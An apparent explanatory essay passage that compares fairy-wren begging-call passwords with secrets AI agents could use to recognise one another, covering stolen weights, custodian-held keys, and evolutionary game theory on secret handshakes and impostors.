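Now suppose a machine duplicates the chick atom by atom, including its brain. The duplicate begs with the right note, and the parents feed it. The original chick stored the note in its brain in both cases, but only the second method copied its memory. The chick's safety therefore depends on what people can copy, and it would no longer be safe if they had such a machine.

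Even then, the duplicate would do the parents less harm than a cuckoo, because it is as closely related to them as the original chick. A copied model is more dangerous than the duplicate chick because whoever runs it decides what it does. The thief can copy a member and give it new instructions instead of teaching an outsider to pass as a member. To do the same in a wren's nest, the machine would have to write the chick's memory of the note into a cuckoo's brain.

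The second thought experiment is about when the agent is copied. A company starts an agent on Monday and tells it a passphrase on Tuesday, which the agent saves in a memory file. If a thief copies the whole agent on Monday, including its memory, the copy won't include the passphrase, but a copy made on Wednesday will. The weights are identical on both days, so the difference comes from what the agent learned in between.

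An owner can recover from a theft by giving the original agent a new secret. Unlike a secret already in the weights, the new one distinguishes the original from every copy made before the owner shared it. But the owner has to be sure of giving it to the original and not the thief's copy. The owner could be sure by controlling the machine that runs the original, but not by messaging an agent that merely gives the right name.

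In the third case, a thief copies the weights on Wednesday but misses the memory file, which holds the passphrase. The copy doesn't have the passphrase, and searching the weights won't reveal it. Because the memory file is part of the agent, this case shows that a secret can be internal to an agent and still stay secret after its weights are stolen.

That protection lasts only while the weights and the memory file stay separate. A thief who copies a whole disk may get both. The company could also combine them by accident if it fine-tunes the model on the agent's saved conversations. The passphrase may then end up in the weights, and every later copy could contain it.

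The comparison also holds for a model that has a secret in its weights, exists in a single copy, and runs as a single instance. No other machine has the secret, so a correct reply from the weights identifies that instance. The secret then works about as well as the wren's note, so weights are not inherently a bad place for a secret. A correct reply no longer identifies the instance once a second copy exists, and a verifier can't tell from the replies whether one does.

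Keeping a model to one copy would be difficult in practice and would require precautions that a chick doesn't need. The owner would have to do without backups, run only one instance at a time and trust everyone with access to the machine.

### Close matches, eavesdropping and time

The chick's only advantage is in copying the note. An impostor may still learn it, and the parents make this easier by accepting approximate matches, whereas a computer can reject a password for one wrong character.

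Parents' behavior can also show a chick how closely its call matches the one they expect. National Geographic reported that fairy-wrens feed a foreign chick less, give more alarm calls and spend more time scanning their surroundings. A young cuckoo can use the difference in food to improve its call, as cuckoos in thornbill nests appear to have done. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that common cuckoo chicks also change their begging with experience, and that playbacks to their hosts showed some begging calls bring more food than others. However, great spotted cuckoos did not come to sound more like their hosts in an experiment that moved them between nests.

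A similar hint would make a computer password much easier to guess. If a login page reported how many digits of a six-digit code were in the right place, someone could work out the code one digit at a time, in at most 60 attempts. If the page reported only whether the whole code was right, it could take a million attempts.

Planted pairs fall between the birds' passwords and a custodian's signature in how exact the match must be. Fine-tuning can erase some of the pairs, so the owner, like the parent birds, has to tolerate some errors and may accept a model that gives 60 correct replies out of 100. A custodian's signature either fits the challenge or doesn't, so it needs no such tolerance.

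The wren's password is also easy to overhear, because the chicks call it at every feed. But a cuckoo that hears the note still has to learn to produce it, while a computer that intercepts a password can resend it exactly.

The wren's note has to work only while parents feed chicks in the nest, which lasts about 12 to 14 days in the eight species that Kleindorfer and colleagues studied. A company may want its agent to keep the same identity for years, which gives thieves much longer to steal the secret. If a secret has a 1% chance of leaking each week, the chance of a leak is about 2% over two weeks and 65% over two years. Short-lived credentials give an agent some of the wren's advantage, but the custodian still has to protect the longer-lived key behind them.

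### When helping pays

Members of a group may use a recognition secret to decide whom to help. Suppose agents meet in pairs, and each can help the other. An agent that helps loses c, and its partner gains b. Members help anyone who shows the secret, while impostors show it but don't help in return.

Let q be the share of impostors among those who show the secret. A member pays c at every meeting but receives b only when its partner is another member, so it gains (1 − q)b − c on average. This is more than zero, and helping is better than staying out altogether, as long as

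q < 1 − c/b.

If b is 3 and c is 1, the limit is two thirds. An impostor receives the same help without incurring c, so it gains (1 − q)b.

| Share of impostors | Average gain of a member | Average gain of an impostor |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, before the first impostor arrives | 2 | 3 |
| 33% | 1 | 2 |
| 67% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 0.3 |

Members can tolerate many impostors before helping stops being worthwhile. But an impostor always gains c more than a member, so if anyone can get the secret and agents copy whichever strategy gains the most, impostors will become more common. Cooperation therefore lasts only if the secret stays exclusive.

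Impostors can quickly outnumber members if they earn higher payoffs. Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026), in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, simulated agents whose chance of reproducing grows exponentially with their payoff. With their standard settings, if impostors' payoff is 1 higher than members', the ratio of impostors to members multiplies by about 2.7 in each generation. If impostors start as 1% of those who show the secret and everyone earns the average for their type, they make up 60% after five generations and 80% after six.

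Someone with stolen weights can add impostors to a group without waiting for generations to pass. If the group has 1,000 member instances, a thief who can pay for the hardware can start 2,000 copies and immediately bring the share of impostors to two thirds. Copies without access to the custodian's key would fail a signature check. Even if the thief stole one member's key, all 2,000 copies would have to share one account, and the other agents could limit how much help any one account receives.

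Only part of this model applies to fairy-wrens. A parent deciding whether to feed chicks faces a similar threshold, with b as the value of raising its own young. But wren chicks don't help the parent in return, so a cuckoo chick gains no advantage over them by not helping. The lasting advantage of c, which comes from not helping, arises in groups whose members help one another, as cooperating AI agents might.

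### Secret handshakes in evolutionary games

The idea that a private signal could start cooperation goes back to Robson's 1990 paper *Efficiency in evolutionary games*. The paper begins with a population settled on a poor but evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that a different strategy can't spread if only a few individuals use it.

Suppose two agents each gain 1 if they both choose A, 2 if they both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. In a population where everyone chooses A, a single agent that switches to B gains nothing. Robson's solution is a mutant that can send a signal without losing anything and checks whether its partner sends it too. It chooses B with other mutants, gaining 2, and A with ordinary agents, gaining 1 as they do. The mutants can therefore spread until everyone chooses B.

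This secret doesn't have to stay exclusive. An agent that copies the signal has no reason to cheat, because it gains nothing by choosing A when its partner chooses B.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, such as the helping game above, each player gains more by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Robson found that when players meet only once, the signal can bring about cooperation temporarily but not permanently. When the same players meet repeatedly, the argument seemed to imply that cooperation must eventually evolve.

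Other economists questioned whether a new signal would always be available. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) summarises objections by Wärneryd in 1991 and Schlag in 1993, among others. The existing population may already use every possible signal, leaving the mutants none of their own. It may also respond to a new signal in a way that makes the mutants do worse than everyone else. Kim and Sobel later tried to avoid these problems by studying which outcomes last when strategies change at random, and Wärneryd by assuming that complex strategies are at a disadvantage.

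AI agents are unlikely to run out of distinct signals, since they can use long random numbers. Wrens have fewer distinct signals available, because parents that accept approximate matches treat many slightly different notes as the same.

Imitation is a more serious problem for agents. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied what happens when mutants can copy the handshake:

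1. Everyone defects.
2. A few mutants with a secret handshake appear. They cooperate with each other, defect against everyone else, and spread.
3. Imitators copy the handshake but always defect, and cooperation collapses.
4. Another group appears with a different handshake, and the cycle starts again.

As mutations become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. In simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could last for long periods. It generally did better when mutual cooperation brought a much larger reward than mutual defection and cheating a cooperator added little to that reward. But in some cases, a larger reward for cheating increased cooperation.

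How much cooperation survives also depends on how quickly members can replace a signal that defectors have discovered. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, gave each individual a visible tag, which they describe as a colour. Some mutations change only whether an individual cooperates, at a rate u, and others change both its strategy and its tag, at a rate v. Cooperators are more common than defectors if

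b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

When b is 3 and c is 1, v has to be larger than u. If helping is less valuable, with b at 1.5, v has to be more than four times u.

The formula describes random mutations, not a company managing its agents, but it suggests that the speed of revocation matters, because a group that replaces its secret faster than impostors acquire it can keep cooperating despite repeated leaks. This favours a key held by a custodian over a secret stored in the weights.

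Abolhasani and colleagues found a similar turnover without building in any secret. Their 1,800 agents could send any of 100 signals, each with a fixed cost, and decided whether to cooperate based on the partner's signal. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survived but defection was more common. In most meetings, one agent cooperated while the other defected. When a signal brought cooperation, it spread, attracted defectors and lost its value, so the most common signals kept changing.

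They also tested the stag hunt, where two cooperators gain 5 each, but an agent that defects against a cooperator gains only 3. Nearly all the agents cooperated, and they settled on a narrower range of signals that took little from their payoffs. This fits Robson's result for the game with choices A and B. Agents that only need to coordinate can use a public signal, because nobody gains by imitating it and then cheating. They need a secret that only they share when an impostor could profit, for example by getting into a company's bank account.

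Cooperation also increased when the agents were on a grid and met only their four neighbours. Groups of neighbours could then agree on a signal that outsiders were less likely to match. Copied AI agents may not get this protection, because a thief can often connect to any group over the internet.

### Repeated meetings and records of conduct

A group can survive some outsiders using its handshake if its members check how a partner behaves afterwards. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) tested 164 programs that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Programs with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced another program in the population. A copy inherited its parent's strategy, including any handshake, but no memory of earlier games, much as a copy of an AI model inherits a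 secret stored in the weights.

The researchers trained three of the programs to take over small populations, and two of these developed handshakes that nobody had designed. One begins by cooperating twice and then defecting once. If its partner does the same, it then cooperates, but it defects again if the partner later defects. Only one other strategy in the study established cooperation with it, and that took about 20 rounds.

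An impostor that knows the opening moves gains little from this program. With b = 3 and c = 1, two members each gain 2 per round after the handshake, or 394 over the remaining 197 rounds of a 200-round match. An impostor that defects in all of those rounds gains 3 in the first and nothing afterwards.

The study also shows that other programs can match a short handshake by chance. Three moves allow only eight openings, and the other trained program cooperated with two existing strategies whose openings happened to resemble its own. Handshakes generally helped programs resist newcomers more than they helped them take over a population. The best invaders were programs trained to get the highest score possible, which could cooperate with many partners.

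An impostor that cheats each partner once and moves on can't be stopped by checking behaviour within a match, so members need to know how a stranger treated others. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which players change partners every round but can see at least two of a new partner's past actions. Cooperation can last if players always cooperate with someone who has no recorded defections, sometimes defect against someone with one, and always defect against someone with two or more.

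In the helping game, when b is 3 and c is 1, this works if players value the next round more than a third as much as the current one. People cooperate less than this theory allows. In experiments with similar games, participants who could see three to six of a partner's past actions cooperated about 50% to 75% of the time.

A record of past behaviour is useful only if it stays with the agent that earned it. If the record is tied to a secret in the weights, a thief's copies can use the honest copies' good reputation, and their cheating counts against every honest copy. A key held by a custodian ties the record to one account, though an owner who can open accounts freely may still escape a bad record by opening a new one.
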